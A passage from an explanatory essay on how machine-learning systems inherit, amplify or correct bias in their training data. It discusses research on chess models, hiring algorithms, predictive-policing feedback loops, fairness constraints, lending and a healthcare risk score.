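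Harder cases lie between these. A criminal record might predict reoffending because of someone's character, because unjust conditions persist after release, or because police watch some people more closely than others, and probably for all three reasons. Such evidence would lose only part of its predictive value in a just world, but the test allows only a pass or a fail. Loi and colleagues expect tools such as COMPAS to fail because they rely on prior arrests, addresses and employment, but nobody has measured how much of their accuracy would remain in a just world.

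The answer also depends on how much injustice one imagines removing. If only the past exclusion of group B is removed, savings still predict repayment. But someone might think that a just society would also insure everyone against illness and unemployment. People with low savings might then repay almost as often as people with high savings, and savings would lose most of their value as evidence. A libertarian who sees no injustice in the lack of such insurance would leave it out of the imagined world and accept savings as evidence.

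## What a learner can correct from its data alone

A system can make fewer mistakes than any of the people it learned from, and it needs no outside help to do so if their mistakes are of the right kind. So when *The Long Arc of Fairness* says of biased data that machine learning "can never be better than the data used to train it", the claim is false if taken literally.

Suppose eleven assessors judge whether applicants are suitable for a job, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority verdict is then right about 92% of the time. A model trained on all their verdicts can do about as well, because its ideal score for an applicant is the share of assessors who would approve, and approving applicants who score above 50% matches the majority verdict.

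Now suppose all eleven share a low opinion of women, so that each recognises a capable woman only 40% of the time. If they still judge separately, the majority recognises her only about 25% of the time, which is worse than any one of them. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the voters share, so it corrects scattered mistakes but makes a shared prejudice worse.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

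In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed the helpful side of this effect in chess. They drew on about a billion games from an online chess site to train models to continue the written record of a game. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, and two others with limits of 1300 and 1500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. The training data included the moves and results, but not the rules or any view of the board.

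Such a model gives every possible next move a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move with the probability it gave that move. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable one. If 40 of 100 players in the same position find the best move and the other 60 split evenly among six different blunders, a model that imitates them perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and almost always near zero.

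At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The improvement came mainly from a few positions. The low temperature raised the weakest model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions.

Zhang and colleagues also proved when this can happen. At temperature 1, a model that exactly imitates a mixture of teachers never beats the best of them, because its average result is the average of theirs. The proof assumes that each teacher is equally likely to have supplied any given example. At a low enough temperature, the model beats them all if and only if always making the most common choice would beat the best teacher. This holds for a single teacher who knows the right answers but sometimes picks at random, and for several teachers who are each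 reliable in a different area and guess elsewhere, provided the test covers more than one area.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. They found less varied moves in the stronger players' data, which fits this explanation but does not prove it, since the players also differed in skill. They add that their results show only that a model can remove errors, and give no evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

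Sampling at a low temperature, which removes blunders in chess, would do harm if the model learned from biased selectors. If they invited 60% of the men and 40% of the women with the same grades, a model sampling at a temperature near zero would invite all of these men and none of the women. A cut-off on predicted probabilities can have a similar effect.

### Specialists and shared misconceptions

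In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that people who know little about a subject often have the same misconceptions, so a majority vote is not always reliable. To study the problem, they simulated experts who wrote sentences about a made-up world of people, countries and occupations. In the first experiment, each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right and held random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

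A minority of 20% can win such a vote because the false beliefs are spread over many answers, and the truth only has to be the most common one. When the only possible verdicts are "suitable" and "unsuitable", all the mistakes fall on the same answer, so if assessors were right 20% of the time, their majority verdict would almost always be wrong.

In the second experiment, Abreu and colleagues gave each expert areas of knowledge and made the experts more likely to write about what they knew. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even when each knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own areas. For example, suppose ten specialists know the truth about a subject and 90 other people believe a myth. If everyone writes one sentence about it, false sentences outnumber true ones by 90 to 10, but if each specialist writes 20, true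 sentences outnumber false ones by 200 to 90. However, the simulated experts' false beliefs appear to have been random substitutions here too, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of specialisation than for a model's ability to overcome a widespread myth.

A third experiment tested the model on facts that no expert knew but that followed from two facts known to different experts. The model answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. So a model can sometimes infer facts that none of its sources knew.

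Specialisation can correct a prejudice against a group only if people who judge the group fairly supply more of the data about it than people who do not. An ordinary selection process does not make that likely, because a prejudiced selector records as many decisions as a fair one. Texts at least contain open moral disagreement, but the amount written on each side need not reflect which side is right.

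### Noise in biased hiring decisions

Random inconsistency can also help by letting through a few people whom a prejudice would normally keep out. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) models this with a recruiter who repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. The recruiter dislikes the better type of candidate but sometimes picks one anyway because of mood, the weather or some other accident. An algorithm then learns to predict job offers from records of who received one.

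Suppose the better type would pass the interview 60% of the time and the other type 20%. If the recruiter picks the better type in 30 of 100 choices, the file will show about 18 offers to the better type (30 × 0.6) and 14 to the other (70 × 0.2). The algorithm therefore ranks the better type higher and, unlike the recruiter, picks it every time. But if the recruiter picks the better type only 20 times, the file will show 12 offers against 16. The algorithm then always picks the worse type, while the recruiter was at least right one time in five. In general, if the recruiter picks the better type with probability *q*, and the two types pass with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₀, the algorithm corrects the prejudice only when

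*q* × *p*₁ > (1 − *q*) × *p*₀

With these pass rates, *q* has to be above 25%. If the rates were 50% and 40%, it would have to be above 44%, so prejudices that do a lot of harm are easier to correct than those that do little. Even a successful correction is incomplete. In the first example, the better type is only slightly ahead in the file, by 18 to 14, when it is really three times as likely to pass. The file would show the true ratio only if the recruiter had chosen at random.

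The correction depends on the interview, which adds information that the recruiter did not have. If the file recorded only whom the recruiter picked, it would contain 30 of the better type and 70 of the worse, and the algorithm would always choose the worse type. The program at St George's was in that position. Biased interviewers can also undo the correction. If they fail half of the better candidates who deserve to pass, the 18 offers fall to nine while the 14 stay the same. If they fail more than two-thirds, the better type gets fewer offers even when the recruiter picks at random, so no amount of noise in the recruiter's picks is enough to correct the bias.

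Cowgill also ran a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would get an offer. The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged the roughly 800 it gave at least a 10% chance of an offer. A virtual coin toss decided whether each of them got an automatic interview or went to the human screeners as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

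About half of the flagged applicants in the usual process got an interview. Of those offered an automatic interview, about 80% were interviewed, and the rest had withdrawn. So for every 100 flagged applicants, the algorithm added about 30 whom the screeners would have turned down. Of these extra applicants, 37% passed, which means about 11 more offers. They were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. They also wrote more code once hired.

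The algorithm helped women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. According to Cowgill, the strongest effects came from applicants whom recruiters usually rejected but had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. But the draft gives no figures for this, and its section on the role of noise has a heading but no text. The experiment is good evidence that an algorithm trained on biased decisions can beat the people who made them, at least for one job at one company, but weaker evidence about why. Cowgill also warns that bias about race or gender may be too consistent for an algorithm to unlearn, even if recruiters' judgments of grades or college subjects are noisy enough to correct.

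### Two worlds with the same records

Cowgill's algorithm could learn from interview results. Often the only record is a judgment that may be wrong, and then even unlimited data can leave open the most important question, which is whether that judgment was right.

The two firms described earlier had identical ratings for different reasons. Suppose a firm does not know which of them it resembles. Its assessors marked 40% of a very large number of women suitable. Those marks may be accurate, or 60% of the women may be suitable and the assessors wrongly rejected a third of the suitable women at random. With a million more files, the firm could estimate the 40% more precisely, but it still could not tell which possibility is true.

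More detail about each woman does not help either. Suppose half of the women have high grades, and assessors marked 60% of them suitable, compared with 20% of the women with low grades. In the first world, those are the true shares of suitable women. In the second, the true shares are 90% and 30%, and random rejection has reduced both by a third. A model that fits the files perfectly gives the two groups scores of 60% and 20% in either world.

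The files can rule out some possibilities. If assessors had marked 80% of some recognisable group of women suitable, they could not have rejected a third of the suitable women in that group, because that would leave at most 67% of the group marked suitable. But this rules out the second world only if the assessors were equally harsh on every kind of woman. If they might have been fairer to that group than to others, the second world remains possible.

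The two possible mistakes are equally large. If the firm trusts the files in the second world, it overlooks 20 suitable women in every 100. If it raises the women's scores by half in the first world, it expects 60 suitable women where there are 40. A blind test of some of the rejected women would show which world the firm is in, since none of them would be suitable in the first world and a third would be in the second. But the test would provide new information that no analysis of the old files can supply.

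### The premise a correction needs

The firm might notice that the same assessors marked 60% of men suitable, and conclude that they underrated the women. That conclusion needs the further premise that women are as suitable as men. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain why such premises are unavoidable. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on from the available measurements of those qualities. For example, a college might care about an applicant's perseverance, but it can observe only the answers to a questionnaire.

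Because nobody can observe people's real qualities directly, any guarantee of fairness depends on an assumption about how those qualities relate to the measurements. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements are accurate, so people differ in reality about as much as their measurements do. "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same range of real qualities, so any large difference between their measurements comes from how they were measured. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women are marked suitable. Under the first assumption, about 60% of men and 40% of women really are suitable. Under the second, if the men's marks are accurate, about 60% of women are suitable too.

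The two assumptions justify opposite policies. If the measurements are accurate, a decision-maker can be fair by treating people with similar measurements similarly. If the groups are really equal and only the measurements differ, the decision-maker can avoid discrimination by giving the groups similar results. But giving similar results to groups that really differ discriminates against the better-qualified group, whose members get worse decisions than less qualified people in other groups. Treating people according to distorted measurements carries the distortion into the decisions.

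For Friedler and colleagues, "we're all equal" can also mean that any current difference between the groups comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as poor schools, and that the decision should therefore ignore it. In the first sense the women's record is biased, while in the second it may be an accurate record of an unjust world. A blind test could refute the first claim but not the second, because the second is a moral claim. Two colleges could agree about every applicant's present ability and still choose different assumptions if one wants to reward achievement at admission and the other the potential applicants had at birth.

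The two assumptions do not cover every possibility. Perhaps 50% of the women are suitable and assessors wrongly rejected a fifth of those, which also gives 40%. Friedler and colleagues recognise that biased measurement can add to a real difference. But a firm that accepts this possibility needs to know how much of the gap to correct, and the files do not contain that number.

### How a fairness constraint can repair the data

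Once someone supplies enough of the missing premise, a learner can correct a surprising amount of the bias in its data. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that a fairness constraint can make a system more accurate, if accuracy means agreement with the truth rather than with the biased data. Computer scientists often describe such constraints as reducing accuracy.

They assume that the best possible rule approves the same share of each group and makes random mistakes at the same rate in each. The same share of each group is therefore suitable. They also assume that one group's data are accurate, while in the other group's data some suitable people are missing or wrongly marked unsuitable, at random. The learner picks the rule with the fewest errors on these data among those that satisfy "equal opportunity", which means approving the same share of the people marked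 suitable in each group.

For example, suppose a file covers 300 men and 100 women, and half of each group have strong CVs. In both groups, 80% of people with strong CVs and 20% of people with weak ones are suitable, but assessors wrongly rejected half of the suitable women.

| | Truly suitable | Marked suitable | Marked unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 men, strong CV | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| 150 men, weak CV | 30 | 30 | 120 |
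| 50 women, strong CV | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 50 women, weak CV | 10 | 5 | 45 |

Without a constraint, the rule that makes the fewest errors on the file approves the men with strong CVs and rejects all the women, because even women with strong CVs were mostly marked unsuitable. This rule disagrees with the file in 85 cases and misjudges the applicant's actual suitability in 110.

Equal opportunity excludes this rule, because the rule approves 80% of the men marked suitable and none of the women. Approving everyone with a strong CV satisfies the constraint, because it approves 80% of those marked suitable in each group (120 of 150 men and 20 of 25 women). This rule differs from the file in 95 cases but from the truth in only 80. Rejecting everyone would also satisfy the constraint, but would differ from the file in 175 cases. Blum and Stangl prove that no permitted rule does better than the correct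 one here.

The method works because the assessors' mistakes were unrelated to the women's CVs. The mistakes halved the number of women marked suitable, but 80% of those marked suitable still had strong CVs, so the bias does not affect comparisons of this share.

Similar constraints can fail. "Equalised odds" also requires the same false positive rate in both groups. Judged by the marks in the file, the correct rule wrongly approves 30 of the 150 men marked unsuitable (20%) and 30 of the 75 women (40%), so equalised odds would exclude it. Requiring equal approval rates fails if suitable women are missing from the file, because the correct rule then approves a smaller share of the women who remain. Blum and Stangl write that this requirement also fails when the only fault is wrong marks. That seems to be a mistake, since wrong marks don't change anyone's CV, and the correct rule in the example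 approves exactly half of each group.

Another option is to reweight the data by counting each woman marked suitable three times. The women's file then balances as the men's does, with a weight of 75 on each side, and the learner approves women with strong CVs. Reweighting corrects for either missing people or wrong marks, but not always for both together. In one of Blum and Stangl's cases, the loss of unsuitable people from the file exactly offsets the wrong marks, so the overall share marked suitable looks right and reweighting changes nothing.

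### When the assumptions fail

Equal opportunity needs an accurately assessed group large enough to outweigh the group whose assessments are biased. If women make up at most a quarter of the file, and the best rule errs less than a third of the time, the method works however many suitable women the assessors wrongly rejected, as long as they did not reject all of them. But suppose the file has 100 men and 300 women, and assessors wrongly rejected four in five suitable women. The correct rule then differs from the file in 152 cases, while rejecting everyone differs in only 80. The learner therefore adopts the useless rule of rejecting everyone, which satisfies equal opportunity.

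The assessors' mistakes may also depend on the CV. Suppose that in the original example they again wrongly rejected 25 women, but all 25 had strong CVs. The file would then show 15 suitable women with strong CVs and 10 with weak ones. The correct rule would approve only 60% of the women marked suitable, compared with 80% of the men, so equal opportunity would exclude the rule it is supposed to recover. Prejudice could well work this way, for instance if assessors objected most to women with long experience.

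Unequal base rates cause a different failure. The lender in the first section's table had accurate data, but its two groups would repay at different rates, so refusing creditworthy people equally often in both groups meant adding far more bad loans than good ones. The constraint that corrects for biased data would make this lender's decisions less accurate. Someone may still want it for moral reasons, but not because it corrects an error in the data.

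*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and other sets of possible rules. The result no longer requires the best rule to make random mistakes at an equal rate, but it still requires that rule to be robust and fair on the undistorted data, and the bias to stay within certain limits. These conditions still depend on data that the learner never sees.

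Outside evidence can sometimes support assumptions such as equal base rates. Blum and Stangl accept that equal base rates may be unrealistic in many settings, but they point to some offences that different groups commit at similar rates even though police arrest one group far more often. A developer who knows this about an offence has a reason, independent of the arrest records, to distrust the gap they show.

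## How past decisions limit later data

Labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A lender finds out whether the people it approved repay their loans, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases him. A blind test of rejected applicants would show a firm whether its assessors had underrated them, but firms don't ordinarily run such tests.

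### Mistakes that never come to light

Suppose a lender earns $200 on each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each default, so it breaks even if 83% of borrowers repay. Among newcomers to the country, 90% would repay, but the lender has made only ten loans to them. There is a 26% chance that eight or fewer of the ten repay. If that happens, the lender estimates the repayment rate at 80% or less and stops lending to newcomers. It gets no more data about them, so the estimate never changes.

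The opposite mistake is temporary. If only 70% of newcomers would repay but nine of the first ten did, the lender would keep lending, and the defaults would soon lower its estimate. The lasting mistake, wrongly shutting a group out, is more likely when the group is small. With 100 early loans instead of ten, the chance of making it with the newcomers would be about 2%.

Developers have several ways to fill in the missing results of rejected people, but none is safe. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe two that are common in recruitment software. One is to count everyone the firm didn't interview as a failure, and the other is to predict the recruiters' decisions instead of the candidates' results. Both treat the recruiters' decisions as if they were correct. A developer can also estimate how rejected people would have done from the results of accepted people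 with similar files. In lending, this fails if the lender accepted nobody similar, or if its staff chose on grounds the files omit. For example, loan officers who approved only the newcomers who impressed them in conversation may have picked unusually reliable ones. Garg, Balachandar and Pierson describe the same difficulty in medicine, where a model that predicts disease can learn only from patients a doctor decided to test.

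### Patrols and recorded crime

In policing, past decisions can also distort the data that they produce. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur, police patrol those places, and the crimes they find there go into the next forecast. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. The balls represent recorded crimes. Each day has three steps:

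1. Draw a ball at random and send the only officer to that neighbourhood.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose that neighbourhoods A and B have equal crime, but past patrols favoured A, so the urn starts with six balls for A and four for B. To keep the numbers simple, the officer finds a crime on every visit. The first four days might go like this:

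| Day | Chance of a patrol in A | Officer goes to | Balls afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | A | 7, 4 |
| 2 | 64% | A | 8, 4 |
| 3 | 67% | B | 8, 5 |
| 4 | 62% | A | 9, 5 |

Other runs would go differently, but A's share has no tendency to move towards the correct 50%. After the first day, it is 7/11 with probability 0.6 and 6/11 with probability 0.4, so its average is still exactly 60%. Ensign and colleagues show that the share eventually settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the balls at the start. When six of the ten starting balls are A's, A ends up with more than half of the patrols in about three-quarters of runs.

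If the crime rates differ even slightly, one neighbourhood eventually gets nearly every patrol. Say an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Sending patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52.4% of them. But when B has 60% of the balls, it receives about 62% of the new ones (0.6 × 11 ÷ (0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 10)), so its share keeps rising towards 100%.

That result describes the very long run. Starting from 100 balls each, B would typically reach 60% only after about 14,000 recorded crimes, and 90% after more than three trillion. The process is faster if the crime rates are further apart. It is also faster if the software discards old records, because each new record then counts for more.

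Reports from residents also weaken the loop, because people can call the police from places where no officer is patrolling. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as officers' discoveries, the formula in the paper gives B 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. But reports may not match the true rates. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites research that found a net loss of 22,200 emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee after police officers beat Frank Jude.

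### The Oakland simulation

The urn model helps explain an earlier result. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading policing product, on Oakland's records of drug crime from 2010 and 2011. The algorithm divides a city into small boxes and forecasts crime in each from a background rate and a temporary rise after every recent crime, much as seismologists forecast aftershocks.

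Lum and Isaac used a national health survey and census data to estimate where drug users lived. Drug use was spread widely across Oakland, but recorded drug crime was not. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports their finding that West Oakland and the area near International Boulevard had 200 times more drug arrests than elsewhere. According to HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, the predictive policing algorithm would have sent patrols almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. When the simulation added the extra crimes those patrols found, the algorithm targeted the same places more strongly.

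Critics objected that people don't always take drugs at home and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replies in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys provide a measure independent of the police. The reply is reasonable, but the study remains a simulation and, as The Markup (2021) points out, did not use any predictions that PredPol had actually made for a police force. PredPol also defended its software by saying that it uses no data on race, but this kind of loop can arise from counts of crimes and places alone.

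### Correcting for where the police went

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of the crimes that officers discover, and a larger share of them in places that get more patrols. Suppose police visit area A on 90% of days and area B on the other 10%, and find a crime on one visit in five in either place. Over 1,000 days, they record 180 crimes in A and 20 in B. The system keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves 18 from each and correctly shows equal crime. This discards 164 of the 200 records, but the police could instead keep them all and give each a weight inversely proportional to the area's patrol rate.

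The researchers tested this on the Oakland data. They compared the area with the most records, which had 609 past incidents, with a randomly chosen area that had seven, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the busier area. In the ordinary urn, which used only discovered crimes, the busier area ended up with all the patrols. With the correction, its share moved towards the correct 61%. PredPol's algorithm also gave forecasts around the correct ratio once the researchers filtered its input, though they stayed noisy.

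These tests assume that officers who visit a place discover crime at its true rate. If officers in the last example recorded only half of what they came across in B, the filtered count would be 18 to 9, and B would get a third of the patrols instead of half. By the earlier tests, the loop is a procedural bias, because better sampling removes it, but unequal recording within each place is a reflective bias and remains after the correction. The method also needs some patrols everywhere, because if police never go to B, there are no discoveries there to keep.

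### When easier credit helps or harms

Lending changes borrowers as well as the data about them, since repaying a loan improves a credit record and defaulting damages it. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) ask whether common fairness rules leave a disadvantaged group better off after one round of loans. In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points to a credit score and default subtracts 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank can expect a profit only if that chance is above 80%. Borrowers whose chance of repayment is between two-thirds and 80% would therefore gain, on average, from loans that would lose the bank money.

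Suppose 100 people from a disadvantaged group apply to a bank for loans. Of these, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance, and 50 have a 50% chance. The bank earns $200 on each repaid loan, loses $800 on each default, and lends to the safest applicants first.

| Share of the group approved | Average change in the group's scores | Bank's profit on the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | $2,000 |
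| 50% | +16.1 | $500 |
| 80% | +4.9 | −$8,500 |
| 100% | −2.6 | −$14,500 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. It rises while new borrowers are likely enough to repay, and then falls. A bank interested only in profit would lend to 20% of the group. Lending to 50% raises the group's average score more than that policy does, and lending to 80% raises it less. Lending to everyone lowers the average score.

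A rule that requires equal approval rates can move a bank to any point on this curve. The risk is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the common rate then stays close to the rate that suits the larger group. Equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, is often more cautious. But if a profit-maximizing bank already approves a larger share of creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group than in the other group, equal opportunity can make it lend less to the disadvantaged group.

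The paper simulates these rules with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity changed it about as much as seeking only profit did. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent so cautiously that neither fairness rule increased lending enough to lower the average.

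Liu and colleagues also consider a direct alternative, in which the bank chooses the approval rate that most improves the group's scores within a limit on lost profit. In the table, a bank willing to give up $1,500 would approve 50%. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) later introduced an algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a model with an unfair long-term effect below a level the user sets. Both approaches need good information about what happens to people after a decision. Liu and colleagues' model also covers only a single round, tracks only a group's average, and assumes that a refusal has no effect on the applicant.

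The case for a fairness rule is stronger if the bank underestimates the group. If the 50 applicants thought to have a 50% chance of repaying actually had a 75% chance, approving everyone would raise the average score by 25.5 points instead of lowering it by 2.6. A bank that has always refused such applicants can't tell from its own files which repayment rate is correct.

### Hiring to learn

One way to find out is to accept some people partly to learn from their results. Cowgill's inconsistent recruiters did something similar by accident, and Li and colleagues tested an algorithm that does it deliberately. They used 88,666 applications, from 2016 to 2019, for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. Recruiters there rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and about 10% of the people they interviewed were hired.

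The researchers trained two algorithms on the applications from before 2018 and let each choose whom to interview afterwards. The conventional algorithm picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty, equal to 1.96 times a measure of how unusual the applicant was compared with the training data. An applicant with an estimated chance of 30% and an uncertainty of two points would score about 34. One with an estimate of 25% and an uncertainty of six points would score about 37 and get the interview instead. As results come in for similar people, the uncertainty shrinks and the estimate counts for more.

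| | Recruiters | Conventional algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was about five points lower than the conventional algorithm's, but both were far higher than the recruiters'. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring algorithm, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. They also made the conventional algorithm match the mix of applicants in each batch of 100. Its estimated hiring rate then dropped to about 10%, probably because it had to select a set number of minority candidates from each batch, whether or not they were strong.

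The study has selective labels too, since nobody knows how applicants whom an algorithm chose but recruiters did not would have done in an interview. The rates of 32% and 27% come from similar applicants whom recruiters did interview. To check whether these groups differed in ways the data did not record, Li and colleagues relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much stricter than others. The strict recruiters did not choose better candidates, which suggests that recruiters were not using valuable information missing from the data. Among applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to be hired.

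This is fairly strong evidence that the company was overlooking good candidates. It is weaker evidence about whether the algorithms learn, because Li and colleagues saw no sign that either one improved over the 16 months. So they simulated a steady rise in Black applicants' likelihood of success, and the exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than the conventional one. When they made minority applicants less likely to succeed instead, the exploring algorithm selected far fewer of them.

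That last result matters for inherited bias because "success" here means that the company's own staff wanted to hire someone. Exploration supplies missing labels but doesn't correct biased ones. If interviewers unfairly marked down Black candidates, exploration would collect more of those unfair marks and the algorithm would learn them faster. Exploration is also riskier in lending than in hiring, because a failed interview takes up a few hours, while a failed loan can leave the borrower with debts and a worse credit record.

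### When everyone uses the same model

A person whom one lender wrongly refuses can usually try another. If the second lender approves the loan and the person repays it, the repayment enters the credit record and may correct the original mistake. Creel and Hellman worry about Jamila, a creditworthy person whom every lender refuses. Her case is also a data problem, because no lender will ever see her repay a loan.

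Suppose ten lenders each refuse 20% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will refuse only about one such applicant in ten million. If they share a model, all ten will refuse the same one in five. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so auditing any single lender would not reveal the difference.

Real systems fall in between, because firms often share only some components. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested the effects of sharing components on standard fairness datasets. Sharing training data reliably made the same people more likely to get bad outcomes from every system. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so comparing groups' average results could miss much of the harm. Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that firms adapt to their own tasks) had mixed effects that depended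 on how firms adapted it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a model can also make firms' decisions worse overall, even if the model is more accurate than what each firm would use alone. Suppose one applicant is much better than the rest. An algorithm spots her 50% of the time and otherwise ranks her near the bottom, while each firm's own recruiters spot her 45% of the time. If two firms share the algorithm, there is a 50% chance that one of them will hire her. If they rely on their own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent, the chance is about 70% (1 − 0.55²).

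### Model-written text as training data

Language models can also create a feedback loop when developers train later models on text that earlier models wrote. Whether this strengthens an inherited bias depends on how the earlier models write. Suppose 70% of the sentences about nurses in a collection of text call the nurse "she", and model-written sentences replace a fifth of the collection. A model that matches the original proportions leaves the figure at 70%. One that nearly always picks the most common word, as models do at low temperature, raises it to about 76%, and a second round to about 81%. If post-training has taught the model to use "she" and "he" equally often, the figure falls to 66% after one round.

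Even a model that matches the proportions of its training data on average can lose rare material by chance. If only three sentences in a million describe a small community accurately, a batch of text the model generates may contain no such sentences, and a later model trained only on that batch would have no accurate description to learn from. Developers can prevent this by keeping the original human text and adding new text to it, but that also keeps any bias in the original.

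## Changing what the system is asked to predict or equalise

Better sampling and exploration fill gaps in a system's data, but the system still learns to predict the same label. Developers can also change the target, either by training the system on a different label or by requiring it to equalise a measure that differs between groups in the data.

### Measures that accept the record

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, divides fairness measures into two kinds. A measure is "bias-preserving" if a system that predicted every label in its data correctly would be certain to pass it, however unfair the labels are, and "bias-transforming" if such a system might fail it.

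Take the selectors in the earlier example, who invited 40 of every 100 men with certain grades and 25 of every 100 women with the same grades. A system that picks out exactly the same people gets these results:

| Measure | What it requires | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | Equal false positive and false negative rates | Passes, with no errors in either group | Bias-preserving |
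| Calibration | Scores that match the share of positives in each group | Passes, since the selectors invited everyone scored 100% and nobody scored 0% | Bias-preserving |
| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates | Fails, with 40% against 25% | Bias-transforming |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the opponents in the COMPAS dispute, both used bias-preserving measures. A tool that predicted rearrest perfectly would have satisfied both measures, even if the police were more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones. Because errors can put people in jail, choosing among such measures is more than an engineering decision about how to balance errors, as Wachter and colleagues describe it. But they are right that neither side's measure tested whether the arrest records were biased. They classify 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review as bias-preserving, though two of these qualify only where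 perfect prediction is possible without using the protected trait.

Developers have good reason to use a bias-preserving measure when their labels are accurate, even though the name can sound like a criticism. If later tests confirmed who had a heart attack, a model should miss an equally small share of heart attacks in men and women. Wachter and colleagues ask only that someone decide whether the pattern in the labels is acceptable before using the measure.

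A bias-transforming measure can leave a large inequality in place. Conditional demographic parity requires equal selection rates only among people who match on a chosen condition, such as salary. The bank that lent only to people with high savings meets this requirement if the condition is savings, even though it approved 70% of group A and 30% of group B. Wachter and colleagues accept that developers may choose whichever condition suits them, but want them to publish it with summary statistics so that regulators and the people affected can dispute it.

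Plain demographic parity is easier to check than equalised odds because it requires only a list of decisions, not the unknown results of rejected people. But it doesn't determine whom to select. If the school still invites 40 in every 100 men, it has to invite 15 more in every 100 women, and any 15 would satisfy parity, even if drawn by lot. To choose well, the school needs a better estimate of who would make a good doctor, which requires a better label than its own past decisions.

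### Predicting illness instead of cost

The earlier example of a hospital that used the cost of care to find its sickest patients resembles a real case. Many American health systems use commercial risk scores to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing time and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using scores, medical records and insurance claims from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

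At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted its label, cost, well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less because they got less care, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were.

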